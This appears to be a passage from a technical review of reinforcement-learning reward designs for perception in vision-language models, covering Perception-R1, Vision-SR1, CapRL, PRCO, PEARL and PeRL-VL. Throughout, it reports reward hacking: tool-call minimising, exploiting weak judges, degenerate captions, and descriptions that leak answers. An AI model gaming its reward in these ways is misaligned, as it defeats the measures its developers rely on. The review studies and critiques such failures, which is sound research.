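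If the best way to learn a perception task is to answer at once, the model practises perception only in very short responses. Yu and colleagues tested the counting model on general image questions and reported gains, but their results are mixed. Scores on five multiple-choice sets changed by at most 0.6 points, and three fell. The clear gains were on MM-Vet (45.6 to 48.9) and LLaVA-Bench (46.5 to 58.2), which both use another model to grade open-ended answers.

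### Training perception before reasoning

Staged methods train perception first and longer problems afterwards, with the aim of getting the benefit of both kinds of training. *From Seeing to Thinking* describes training Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages, with 90 steps on perception questions, 375 on text-only mathematics and 465 on visual reasoning. All three stages use rewards for correct answers and format.

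The perception questions come from 15,000 images with detailed captions. A language model reads only the caption and writes a multiple-choice question about a detail, such as how many streetlamps are reflected in a river. The question is kept if a VLM answers it correctly from the caption but incorrectly from the image. This filter selects details that VLMs misread, but it can also select errors in the captions, because a VLM that reads the image correctly will then disagree with the answer taken from the caption.

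The researchers compared this first stage with supervised fine-tuning on captions. The table shows average accuracy after all three stages on four perception tests and four visual mathematics tests.

| First stage | Perception, 7B | Perception, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 76.3% | 79.2% | 37.0% | 45.2% |
| Fine-tuning on captions | 75.7% | 79.2% | 37.0% | 51.1% |
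| Reinforcement learning on perception questions | 77.2% | 80.4% | 42.3% | 51.1% |

Reinforcement learning gave better perception than imitation in both models, by 1.5 and 1.2 points, but in mathematics it helped only the 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of data may explain part of the difference, since imitation used whole captions and reinforcement learning used questions chosen for their difficulty.

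The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.3% on six tests when perception training came before visual reasoning training, compared with 67.3% after visual reasoning training alone. In the smaller model, perception training mainly prevented losses. Its accuracy on MMStar fell from 64.4% to 62.8% without perception training, but only to 64.1% with it.

The order of the stages mattered, but the results support leaving visual reasoning until last more clearly than they support putting perception first. Swapping perception and text-only mathematics made almost no difference. Starting with visual reasoning and ending with perception lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's overall average from 59.8% to 55.9%, below the untrained model's 56.7%. The same change lowered the other model's average by only about a point.

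In *Perception Before Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also train perception first, but they score the model's description of the image instead of its answer. After fine-tuning the model, they select 36,000 questions that it answers correctly in all eight attempts. Rewarding correct answers would provide no training signal here because every rollout would earn the same score, but the descriptions still differ in quality. The main rewards are the description's similarity to the image, as measured by a model related to CLIP, and the share of a larger VLM's keywords that the description mentions. The second stage rewards correct answers on 49,000 questions that the model only sometimes gets right.

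The keyword reward doesn't penalize invented details, so the model can raise its score without risk by writing longer descriptions. Its responses grew to an average of 486 tokens, and its accuracy on MathVista dropped from 69.8% to 69.1%. With a length penalty, the average fell to 359 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.4%. The similarity reward may have added little, since ordinary CLIP similarity was nearly useless on the graph puzzles, but Chen and colleagues didn't report how well their version tracks accuracy.

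After both stages, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 76.0% on MathVista. Training only on reasoning gave 74.3%, and combining both kinds of reward in a single stage gave 72.7%. The lead over reasoning alone is 17 questions out of 1,000, which could be due to chance.

### Perception rewards in Qwen3-VL

Developers of general-purpose models also reward correct perceptual answers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes two phases of reinforcement learning for a model family with up to 235 billion parameters. The first uses about 30,000 questions whose answers a rule or program can check, including visual grounding, visual puzzles, mathematics and code. The second covers a wider range of tasks, such as captioning, reading text, parsing documents and locating objects. Rules score some responses in this phase, and other Qwen models score the rest against reference answers.

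Some tasks in the second phase target known mistakes. The developers included difficult clock faces and counting problems with unexpected numbers of objects, because fine-tuning had left the model with strong but wrong priors. When they trained the model to examine images with tools, it learned to hack the reward by making a single tool call however hard the task was. They therefore added a reward for making about as many calls as a larger model estimated were needed.

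The report gives no formulas, thresholds or weights for the perception rewards, and it doesn't compare the model with one trained without them. It is also hard to guess how much these rewards contributed, because so much perception training came earlier. The developers had already generated a million examples of locating points in diagrams and two million questions about reading diagrams, and they describe building perception and language reasoning separately before combining them.

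### Reading an image inside a longer problem

A model can score higher on visual mathematics by reasoning better, so higher scores don't show whether perceptual skill carries over. Counting misreadings in the solutions is a more direct test. *From Seeing to Thinking* does this for Qwen3-VL-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. Of 3,044 responses to mathematics problems with images, 857 contained a perception error before training. That number fell to 805 after training on all the data mixed together, or to 781 after staged training.

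The decline is real but modest, about 9% for staged training. The difference of 24 between the two methods is small, given that the judge agreed with people on 33 of 40 responses. Both versions included the perception questions, so measuring how many errors those questions prevented would require the same count for a model trained on reasoning alone.

Some carry-over is plausible, since the perception stage raised scores on several tests that it didn't resemble. But it may be narrow, as it was for the coordinate plots, where the skill hardly spread to other visual formats. Earlier practice can also make misreadings rarer, but the staged methods end with the ordinary answer reward, which still gives full credit to misreadings that happen to lead to the right answer.

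## Perception-R1: checking what the model read against annotations

Perception-R1, which Xiao and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, adds a score for reading the figure to the usual answer reward. It is not Yu and colleagues' system of the same name. Before training, Xiao's team lists facts that a solver needs from each figure. During training, a language model judges how many of those facts appear in each response. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved on all eight test sets, but most of the improvement came from the answer reward and a penalty for repetition. The experiments also show how easily a model can learn to exploit a weak judge.

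### From a correct solution to a list of facts

Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, solve the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K, and kept the 1,442 it answered correctly. Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only model, then extracted from each solution the facts about the figure that the problem's text didn't mention.

In one problem, two chords AC and DF lie equally far from the centre G of a circle with radius 26, and the task is to find the length DE. The list includes "GE = 10" and "GE is perpendicular to DF". These give a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 26 and one side of 10, so DE is $\sqrt{26^2 - 10^2} = 24$. The list leaves out the colours of the lines because the solution doesn't depend on them.

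Gemini could also have misread a figure and still answered correctly, so Xiao and colleagues checked 100 of the problems by hand and found minor errors in four. They also sorted the 99 facts listed for 30 problems. Of these, 81 could come only from the figure, 10 required some reasoning, and 8 repeated the problem's text. In GeoQA+, another set of geometry problems, only 29 of 114 facts depended on the figure. A perception reward built on GeoQA+ would mostly have rewarded facts that didn't depend on the figure, so they chose Geometry3K.

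### From the list to a reward

The judge, again Qwen2.5-32B, receives the list and the response but not the image. It marks each fact 1 if the response contains it and 0 if not. For a list of $m$ facts with marks $o_1, \dots, o_m$, the perception reward is the fraction present:

$$r_v = \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_m}{m}.$$

The full reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_f + 0.9\,r_a + 0.7\,r_v + r_p,$$

where $r_f$ is the format reward, $r_a$ the reward for a correct answer, and $r_p$ a penalty for repeating the same sequences of words.

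Suppose the model writes four rollouts on the circle problem, all in the right format and without repetition, and the list has just the two facts above.

| Rollout | Facts stated | Answer | $r_v$ | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without $r_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | 24 | 1 | 1.70 | +1.56 | +1 |
| B | Neither, and it guesses | 24 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.03 | +1 |
| C | Both, followed by a slip in the arithmetic | 22 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.41 | −1 |
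| D | The right angle, but it reads GE as 16 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −1.18 | −1 |

The update now barely encourages the lucky guess in B. Because the answer has more weight than the facts, the update still discourages C's accurate reading, though less than before.

### Errors before and after training

To show that rewarding answers does not eliminate perception errors, Xiao and colleagues first trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with the usual rewards for answers and format. Three annotators then examined 50 of each model's wrong responses to geometry problems in MathVista. They found that Qwen2-VL-7B had misread something essential to the answer in 72% of these responses, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 78%. Among 25 wrong responses per model on MathVerse, the shares were 68% and 76%.

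These numbers show that misreading was the main remaining problem on figure-heavy geometry, but not how training affected perception. For example, if a model makes 60 perception errors and 40 reasoning errors, and training removes 23 of the reasoning errors, the share of perception errors rises from 60% to 78% even though the model reads as well as before.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its starting model on the same 50 MathVista problems, using McNemar's exact test. This test ignores the problems that both models read correctly or both misread. It counts the problems that only the starting model read correctly ($b$) and those that only the trained model read correctly ($c$). If training made no difference, each of these $n = b + c$ problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least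 as uneven as the observed one:

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

With a split of 1 to 5, $p$ is $2 \times (1 + 6)/64$, or about 0.22, which is above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

| Model and training | Only starting model correct | Only trained model correct | Problems read correctly, before → after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, answer reward | 1 | 5 | 19 → 23 | 0.22 |
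| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer reward | 2 | 4 | 22 → 24 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with perception reward | 2 | 10 | 22 → 30 | 0.04 |

(The final 30 follows from the counts in the same row.)

Xiao and colleagues conclude that answer rewards fail to improve perception effectively, but a test on 50 problems could easily miss a real improvement. If a model's results before and after training differ on only six problems, the difference is significant only if all six change in the same direction. If training fixed the reading of 10% of problems and spoiled it for 2%, as the counts for Qwen2-VL suggest, a 50-problem test would give a significant result only about one time in five. Both models read slightly more problems correctly after training, and the data are compatible with either no change or a useful gain. Ye and colleagues describe the finding more cautiously, as no significant difference from the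 starting model. Their larger test of finding named points showed a small but measurable gain in a 7-billion-parameter model after answer-only training on Geometry3K.

The last row doesn't prove that the perception reward works better than the answer reward, even though one result is significant and the other isn't. Each test compares a trained model with its starting model, not with the other trained model. Perception-R1 read 30 problems correctly, and the model trained with the answer reward read 24. A McNemar test between the two would be significant only if Perception-R1 had correctly read all 24 problems that the other model did. If it had misread just one of them, the split would be seven to one and the p-value would be 0.07. Xiao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

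The annotators' counts also directly measure lucky misreadings. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL answered 30 of the 50 problems correctly and misread the figure in 11 of those 30. After training on answers, it answered 38 correctly and misread the figure in 15 of those 38. So more than a third of its correct answers followed a misreading, both before and after training. For Qwen2-VL, the share was around a fifth.

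*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that answer rewards mainly improve reasoning. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues classified errors on WeMath, a set of mathematics problems with images, before and after training with GRPO. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but the number of perception errors hardly changed.

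### How much the perception reward adds

Perception-R1 scores 54.3% on MathVerse, compared with 47.4% for its starting model. The ablations show how much each part of the reward contributes to this gain. Each row below uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the same 1,442 problems.

| Training | MathVerse | MathVista | WeMath | MMMU-Pro | EMMA | Average of eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 68.1 | 61.4 | 37.0 | 24.9 | 47.4 |
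| Answer and format (GRPO) | 51.3 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 24.9 | 50.6 |
| GRPO with repetition penalty | 53.0 | 73.6 | 70.4 | 40.1 | 27.9 | 51.7 |
| GRPO with perception reward | 52.6 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 51.6 |
| GRPO with both (Perception-R1) | 54.3 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 53.0 |

On MathVerse, the answer reward accounts for 3.9 points of the 6.9-point gain and the repetition penalty for 1.7. The perception reward adds the remaining 1.3, raising the score from 53.0% to 54.3%. On average it adds about 1.4 points, roughly as much as the repetition penalty, which does not involve images. Xiao and colleagues write that removing either part lowers accuracy on every test set, but their figures show slightly higher scores on EMMA without them.

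The perception reward helped most on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, where it added 3.6 points. This gain is encouraging because the training problems were all geometry. But each row appears to come from a single run, and the 0.6-point gain on MathVista amounts to about six questions.

The weight of the perception reward made little difference. With weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the average stayed between 52.5% and 53.0%. One reason is that GRPO's normalization scales up small differences in reward when all the rollouts for a problem are correct, as in VAPO. Xiao and colleagues compare these results with 50.6% at a weight of zero, but that figure comes from GRPO without the repetition penalty. The fair baseline, which includes the penalty, is 51.7%, so the gain is 0.8 to 1.4 points.

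The Perception-R1 paper also stresses that its model beats Vision-R1, which used more than 100 times as much data. Most of this efficiency doesn't come from the perception reward either, at least on MathVista. Plain GRPO on the same 1,442 problems scored 73.3%, slightly above Vision-R1's 73.1%.

Training on other data gave similar results. After training on 16,800 problems without any geometry, mostly about icons and charts, the full method averaged 2.1 points more than GRPO. In an outside evaluation on MathVista, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VTPerception-R1*, measured 67.2% for Perception-R1 and 66.4% for its starting model, a gain of 0.8 points compared with the 6.1 that Xiao and colleagues had found. Differences in prompts or answer extraction could explain part of this gap, but other trained models, such as Vision-R1 and MM-Eureka, scored within two points of Xiao and colleagues'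 figures in the same evaluation.

### Repetition, weak judges and a gamed reward model

When Xiao and colleagues added the perception reward on its own, the model's responses became more repetitive and its reasoning got worse. This is unsurprising, because the perception reward doesn't penalize restating a fact, and each restatement gives the judge another chance to detect it. The repetition penalty removes that incentive, so part of its benefit comes from correcting a side effect of the perception reward, although the table shows that the penalty also helps without that reward.

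The judge's ability mattered much more than the reward's weight. Xiao and colleagues repeated the training with smaller Qwen2.5 models as judges, and the results got steadily worse as the judge shrank. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 46.1% on MathVerse and 24.2% on MathVision, both below the starting model's scores. The perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early in these runs, which is a typical sign of reward hacking.

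A judge that makes random mistakes does less harm. Xiao and colleagues tested this by reversing a fixed share of the 32-billion-parameter judge's marks at random. If a mark flips with probability $f$, a fact the response states earns $1-f$ on average and one it omits earns $f$. With $f = 0.2$, these values are 0.8 and 0.2, so the reward still favours stating the fact, but by a smaller margin. The average score fell from 53.0% to 51.9% with 10% of marks reversed and to 51.5% with 20%. Xiao and colleagues point out that both scores are above plain GRPO's, but the same training without any perception reward reached 51.7%, so reversing 20% of marks cancelled the benefit.

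A model can learn to trigger a judge's mistakes only if they follow a pattern. If a weak judge regularly accepts a vague phrase as proof that a fact is present, training will make that phrase more common. The judge's overall error rate is therefore an incomplete guide to how safe it is. A judge that is right 90% of the time could still be a poor reward if its errors are systematic.

Xiao and colleagues also tried a reward that didn't use the list. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was given the image and the response and scored how well they matched from 0 to 1. This score rose rapidly and levelled off after about 100 steps, and from then on the model's reward for correct answers was lower than Perception-R1's. The model scored 66.3% on WeMath, below the 69.5% of plain GRPO, but did almost as well on MathVerse as with the list. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking but don't identify what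 the model did to get the high match scores.

An experiment on image captions shows more clearly how a model can exploit a single overall score. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro graded captions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. They contained fewer false claims but also left out more of what the image showed. A stronger judge doesn't prevent this, because a short, safe caption does contain few errors.

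The list makes judging easier because the judge only has to compare two texts. The teacher reward on Wu and colleagues' puzzles also relied on comparing two texts, and it tracked true perception closely.

### False claims outside the list

Perception-R1's reward measures recall, the share of the listed facts that the response contains, but not precision, the share of the response's claims that are true. It therefore comes close to checking that a description is sufficient, without checking that it is faithful. Suppose rollout A also claims that AC is a diameter, which can't be true if AC lies 10 units from the centre. The total reward stays at 1.70 as long as the answer is still 24.

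The instructions also tell the judge to base its judgment only on whether the information is present, "not on its correctness or relevance", so a response that gives GE as 10 in one line and as 12 in another could get full marks for that fact. Each list comes from one solution, so a response that solves the problem another way may lose credit for not mentioning something it didn't need.

Ding and colleagues address part of this by adding a consistency reward to a similar recall score. It measures how many of the facts used in the reasoning and the answer also appear in the description or the question, and it drops to zero if they clearly conflict. A false claim still passes if the model puts it in the description first. Removing the consistency reward lowered scores on all six test sets, by 0.1 to 3.3 points. Removing their reward for visual facts lowered accuracy on science diagrams from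 80.8% to 78.8% but raised it on MathVista from 65.0% to 66.6%.

Catching false claims in general requires checking them against the image, because no list of useful facts covers everything a response might say. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this for captions. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. In the version that counts only the model's own errors, the reward is

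$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{weighted errors}}{\text{largest weight} \times \text{number of differences}}.$$

With equal weights, if the judge finds five differences and the model has one wrong colour and one missing object, the reward is 0.6. Unnecessary hedging and repetition also count as errors. A second version compares the model's errors with those in the reference. It kept omissions low but gave the model more incentive to add claims. The first version steadily reduced false claims without a large increase in omissions.

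*VCap* (2026) likewise checks every apparent omission or contradiction against the image, so that a mistake in the reference doesn't count against an accurate caption. Perception-R1 rewards the model for repeating a mistake in the list. For video captions, *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives no credit for unsupported claims but some credit for accurate details that the reference omits. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning by reducing the advantage of the tokens in false claims.

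All of these methods need a judge that can read the image, and the judge's mistakes can again affect what the model learns. PEARL, a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids using a judge during training by asking the model short questions whose answers a rule can check. GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of these questions for each problem in advance, with answers such as a number or a label. The model answers the checklist separately from the problem and earns a reward for each correct answer. If it gets every question wrong in all five attempts, PEARL skips training on the problem itself.

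On six sets of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 44.2% with GRPO, 45.8% with the checklist added and 47.9% with the full method, which also changes how problems are selected and weighted. Scores also rose over GRPO for a 32-billion-parameter model (54.6% to 56.0%) and Qwen3-VL-8B (61.1% to 63.5%). A longer checklist based on a detailed description of each image did worse, at 45.5%, which supports Xiao and colleagues' decision to list only facts relevant to the solution. But some checklist questions involve a calculation or work backwards from the answer, so the gains may not come from perception alone.

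PEARL also doesn't check the solution that the model writes. A model could correctly answer "10" when asked for the length of GE and still use 16 in its solution. When PEARL reduces the weight of a problem because of poor checklist answers, it does so equally for all solutions to that problem, so a lucky guess and a sound solution still get the same advantage.

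## Vision-SR1: testing a description by answering without the image

Another way to score a description is to test whether a reader can use it to answer the question without seeing the image. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model this way, using the model itself as the reader, as in the self-reward on the graph and Sudoku puzzles. On average, models trained with this method scored 1 to 2 points higher than models trained on answers alone with the same response format. But the test checks only whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, so a description can pass even if it includes false details or simply states the answer.

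### Two passes by the same model

Training on a question goes like this:

1. In the first pass, the model sees the image and the question. It writes a description, then its reasoning, then an answer.
2. In the second pass, the same model gets the question and its own description, but not the image. It reasons again and gives a second answer.
3. A checker compares both answers with the correct one, $a^*$. If $a$ is the first answer and $\hat{a}$ the second, the two rewards are

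$$r_{\text{ans}} = \mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}, \qquad r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{a} = a^*] + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}},$$

where $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is the format reward and $\alpha$ its weight.

4. The algorithm computes a separate advantage for each reward and gives the two resulting losses equal weight.

Suppose a drawing shows a rectangle with sides marked 12 and 5, and the question asks for the length of the diagonal, which is 13. The table leaves out the format reward.

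| Rollout | Lengths in the description | First answer | Second answer | Answer advantage | Visual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 and 5 | 13 | 13 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 12 only | 13 | 17, after assuming a square | +1 | −1 |
| C | 12 and 5 | 14, a slip | 13 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 12 and 9 (misread) | 15 | 15 | −1 | −1 |

Rollout B's description omits a length needed to answer the question. The first answer is still right because the model can see the image while it reasons and can read the 5 from it. A and B therefore get the same answer reward, and only the second pass reveals the omission.

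It is unclear whether the visual reward trains the description. Li and colleagues write that each reward trains its own part of the response, but their equations apply the visual advantage to the tokens of the second pass, where the description is part of the prompt. If the equations are taken literally, they reward the model for reasoning well from a description rather than for writing a good one, and B's incomplete description keeps its answer advantage of +1.

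The method needs no additional model. In one comparison, the second pass increased the time for 20 training steps from about 10.5 hours to 13.

### What the second pass adds

Li and colleagues trained three models for 200 steps on about 47,000 questions from 24 public datasets. They also trained each model on the same questions with only answer and format rewards and no description. For the two Qwen models, they trained a third version that wrote descriptions, but without the visual reward or the separate losses. The table shows average scores over seven test sets.

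| Model | Untrained | Answer reward, no description | Answer reward, with description | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | – | 49.5 |

Writing a description made little difference by itself. The visual reward and separate losses together added 1.2 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.9 for the larger one, but no experiment tested them one at a time. About three fifths of the larger model's gain came from VisNumBench, a test of number sense, where the score rose from 35.7 to 43.5. On MMMU-Pro, the full method scored 2.1 points lower than the version without the visual reward.

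Some of the gain may come from better reasoning, because the second pass also trains the model to solve problems from text. On MATH-500, a set of text-only mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.4 to 68.2 after training on answers, but only to 70.8 with Vision-SR1.

Li and colleagues also looked for responses like rollout B, in which the answer is right but the description is insufficient. They gave each description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted the cases where Gemini failed but the model's own answer was correct. The visual reward lowered their share from 9.1% to 8.4% in the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the seven test sets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 8.7% with or without the reward. (The paper prints averages of 9.8% and 10.1% for the larger model, which don't match its scores on the individual sets.) The paper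 calls this measure the language shortcut rate, but it would also count responses in which the model read a missing length from the image while reasoning, which isn't a language shortcut.

Other groups' tests of the released models had mixed results. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, measured an average of 44.9 for the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly below the 45.5 of a model they had trained with GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' tests for PEARL, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 and their GRPO model scored 44.2. The 3-billion-parameter version beat GRPO in both evaluations. Because the training data differed, these comparisons provide little evidence about the visual reward itself.

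### Other readers and other checks

A stronger reader should avoid some of the noise that made one-attempt self-reward unreliable on the puzzles. MoCA, Wang and colleagues' method for adjusting penalties on the description, uses a 14-billion-parameter text-only model. According to Li and colleagues, *Visionary-R1* (2025) also gets its supervision from a separate text-only model. It requires the VLM to write a caption before reasoning.

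Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, use a separate reader to train a model that only writes captions. The model describes an image without seeing any question. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption, and the caption's reward is the share it gets right:

$$R = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{questions sampled}}.$$

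Because the model doesn't answer questions itself, there is no answer-only baseline. Xing and colleagues instead compared this reward with rewards from judges that look at the image and grade the caption. They measured how well another text-only model could answer questions from the captions, averaged over a range of test sets. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 39.9, and CapRL raised this to 48.3, level with the untrained 72-billion-parameter version. One judge scored short captions higher, and training on its scores produced captions that read only ":description", which lowered the result to 38.4. Another scored long captions higher, and the model trained on its scores learned to add irrelevant text and reached 42.5.

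This evaluation closely resembles the training reward, so it favours CapRL. In a second, more independent experiment, Xing and colleagues used captions to train new VLMs and tested them on ordinary image questions. With the same images, VLMs trained on CapRL's captions averaged 58.7, compared with 56.7 for those trained on captions from ShareGPT4V, an existing dataset.

Miao and colleagues train one model as both the writer and the reader of descriptions, in a method called PRCO. As the Observer, the model writes four descriptions for each question. As the Solver, it writes eight answers from each description. A description's reward is the share of its eight answers that are correct, while the answers receive the usual rewards for correctness and format. The Solver sees the image only after the first 40 of 200 training steps. When it saw the image from the start, the 7-billion-parameter model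 averaged 47.2 instead of 49.6, probably because the Solver learned to ignore the descriptions.

*More Than the Final Answer* (Just, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the blind reader with a judge that sees the image. In its method, PeRL-VL, GPT-4o checks the description sentence by sentence, then as a whole, and passes it only if every sentence is correct and the description would be enough to solve the problem without the image.

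PEARL doesn't score a description at all. It uses the model's average score on the checklist, $\bar{R}_p$, to scale the updates from its solutions:

$$\hat{A}_r \leftarrow \hat{A}_r \cdot \min(\bar{R}_p,\, 0.5).$$

The advantages shrink to a fifth of their size if the model gets 20% of the checklist right, and to half if it gets 50% or more right.

The next table compares each method with training on answers alone. The test sets differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

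| Method | What checks perception | Answer reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1, 7B | The model itself, without the image | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MoCA, 7B | A text-only model | 57.7 | 60.5 |
| PRCO, 7B | The model itself, without the image for 40 steps | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| PeRL-VL, 7B, reinforcement learning only | GPT-4o, with the image | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| PEARL, 7B | A rule that marks checklist answers | 44.2 | 47.9 |
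| Visionary-R1, 3B | A text-only model | 34.8 | 33.6 |

The baseline for PRCO is DAPO, which shares more of PRCO's training settings than GRPO does (GRPO scored 45.5). PRCO generates more responses per question than DAPO, but it still beat DAPO with 12 responses when limited to four answers per description, 16 in total. The Visionary-R1 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared the released model with a GRPO model trained on other data, so they don't show that Visionary-R1's caption reward did harm.

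The larger gains also reflect other changes to training. Skipping or scaling down problems by checklist score seems to contribute little unless the model also learns from the checklist. When Zhang and colleagues set the weight of the checklist loss to zero, the average score was 44.8, 0.6 points above GRPO.

### Descriptions that contain the answer

If rollout B's description ended with "so the diagonal is 13", any reader without the image could copy the answer, and the description would earn the full reward without giving the missing length. Vision-SR1 describes no defence against this. Its prompt requires a description detailed enough to "lead to the correct answer" but includes no instruction to leave the answer out.

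MoCA's prompt restricts the perception sections to information extracted from the images, but the model can still put its conclusion there. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to identify which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides. It writes in the perception text that the other three are present and that "AWS does not appear anywhere in the slides", which is the answer. The earlier comparison with human judgements wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because people were asked only whether the text was enough to deduce the answer.

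PeRL-VL's judge has no instruction to reject such descriptions either. A description that states the correct answer is sufficient, and the answer itself is true, so the description could pass both checks.

CapRL has the strongest protection, because the model writes its caption before anyone asks a question and so can't know which answer to include. But the caption has to cover everything someone might ask about, whereas a description written for one question can concentrate on what matters for that question.

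In PRCO, the model sees the question when it writes the description but is told not to give the final answer. Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the question and the description, and a description that gives away the answer gets zero reward. Removing this check lowered the average over eight test sets from 49.6 to 48.7. Most of the loss came from WeMath, which fell from 50.3 to 44.2, and on two sets the model did slightly better without the check. Miao and colleagues don't report how often descriptions leaked answers, so it is unclear how serious the problem was.

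Banning descriptions from leaking the answer makes little sense for some questions. If the question is what number appears on a card, an accurate description has to contain the answer. The ban is useful only when the answer requires a further step, such as calculating a rectangle's diagonal from its two sides.

### Readers that guess or fail

Suppose a reader answers correctly with probability $s$ from a sufficient description and with probability $g$ from an insufficient one. On average, a sufficient description then earns

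$$s - g$$

more than an insufficient one. A weak reader lowers $s$ by making mistakes. A strong reader raises $s$, but it may also raise $g$. Given only the side of 12, it might guess 13 because 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a well-known right triangle.

Wang and colleagues' human judgements can be used to estimate $s$ and $g$. Their reader answered correctly from 550 of the 640 descriptions that people considered sufficient, so $s$ was about 0.86, and from 44 of the 339 that people considered insufficient, so $g$ was about 0.13. The reader therefore failed on 90 sufficient descriptions, about twice the number of insufficient ones on which it succeeded. MoCA's reduced penalty for accurate descriptions doesn't help when the reader fails on a sufficient description, because it applies only if the reader succeeds.

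To reduce guessing in CapRL, Xing and colleagues kept a question only if a 3-billion-parameter VLM answered it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Some guessable questions will still get through, since a guess among several options is often wrong. They also shuffled the options and averaged over several attempts. Increasing the number of attempts from one to four raised the average score on five test sets from 47.3 to 48.4, and eight attempts brought no further gain.

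PRCO's eight answers per description also reduce noise, and its reader improves during training. When a fixed, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the descriptions instead, the final average was 1.4 points lower. To test the reward directly, Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate four descriptions for each of 200 questions. The reward and the ratings ranked pairs of descriptions in the same order 73.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

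However, PRCO's test becomes easier to pass after step 40, when the Solver can see the image. A description that omits the side of 5 can then earn full marks because the Solver can read the length from the image. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this. Hiding the image throughout training makes the test stricter, but it lowered the final average to 47.7. They suggest that some spatial and geometric details are too hard to put into words.

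### False details in a sufficient description

A model that answers without the image can't check the description against it. If rollout A also described the rectangle as red when it is blue, the second pass would still give 13 and the visual reward would not change. A false detail lowers the reward only if it changes the answer. Passing therefore shows at most that a description was sufficient to answer the question, though Li and colleagues call a description that passes faithful. The same limit applies to MoCA and PRCO. CapRL penalizes a false detail only if one of its questions depends on that detail.

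PeRL-VL is the only one of these methods that checks the whole description for truth. Just and colleagues tried adding the description reward to the answer reward and also tried gating, with the formula

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.9\,\big[\gamma\, r_{\text{ans}} + (1-\gamma)\, r_{\text{ans}}\, r_{\text{desc}}\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the description has no effect. With $\gamma = 0$, a correct answer earns its reward only if the description passes, so Rollout A with the wrong colour would get 0.1 instead of 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it would get 0.55.

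| Reward | Average of five test sets | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.6 | 43.8 |
| Answer only ($\gamma = 1$) | 64.3 | 37.7 |
| Answer plus description | 66.6 | 47.3 |
| Soft gate ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 66.9 | 46.1 |
| Hard gate ($\gamma = 0$) | 67.2 | 47.2 |

The three ways of including the description reward gave similar results. About two thirds of the hard gate's average gain over the answer reward came from HallusionBench, where a check for false details should help most. But the model trained on answers alone didn't have to write a description, so the response format may explain some of the difference. Answer rewards don't always lower the HallusionBench score. In Li and colleagues' experiments, answer rewards raised the same starting model's score from 51.7 to 66.6.

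A weaker judge helped less. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own descriptions with access to the image, its HallusionBench score was 40.2, higher than with answer rewards but lower than the untrained model's score.

Just and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the reasoning in training responses with correct answers. It found an error in 41% of these responses under the answer reward and 33% under the hard gate. Because GPT-4o had also supplied the training reward, the model may partly have learned to write reasoning that GPT-4o accepts.

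Even after this training, the descriptions were not always sufficient. In one published example, the question asked for a missing amount in a table of company accounts. The fully trained PeRL-VL model's description listed the row headings but none of the figures. The model then read the figures from the image while reasoning and answered correctly.

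## Perceval: giving credit to single visual claims, steps and tokens

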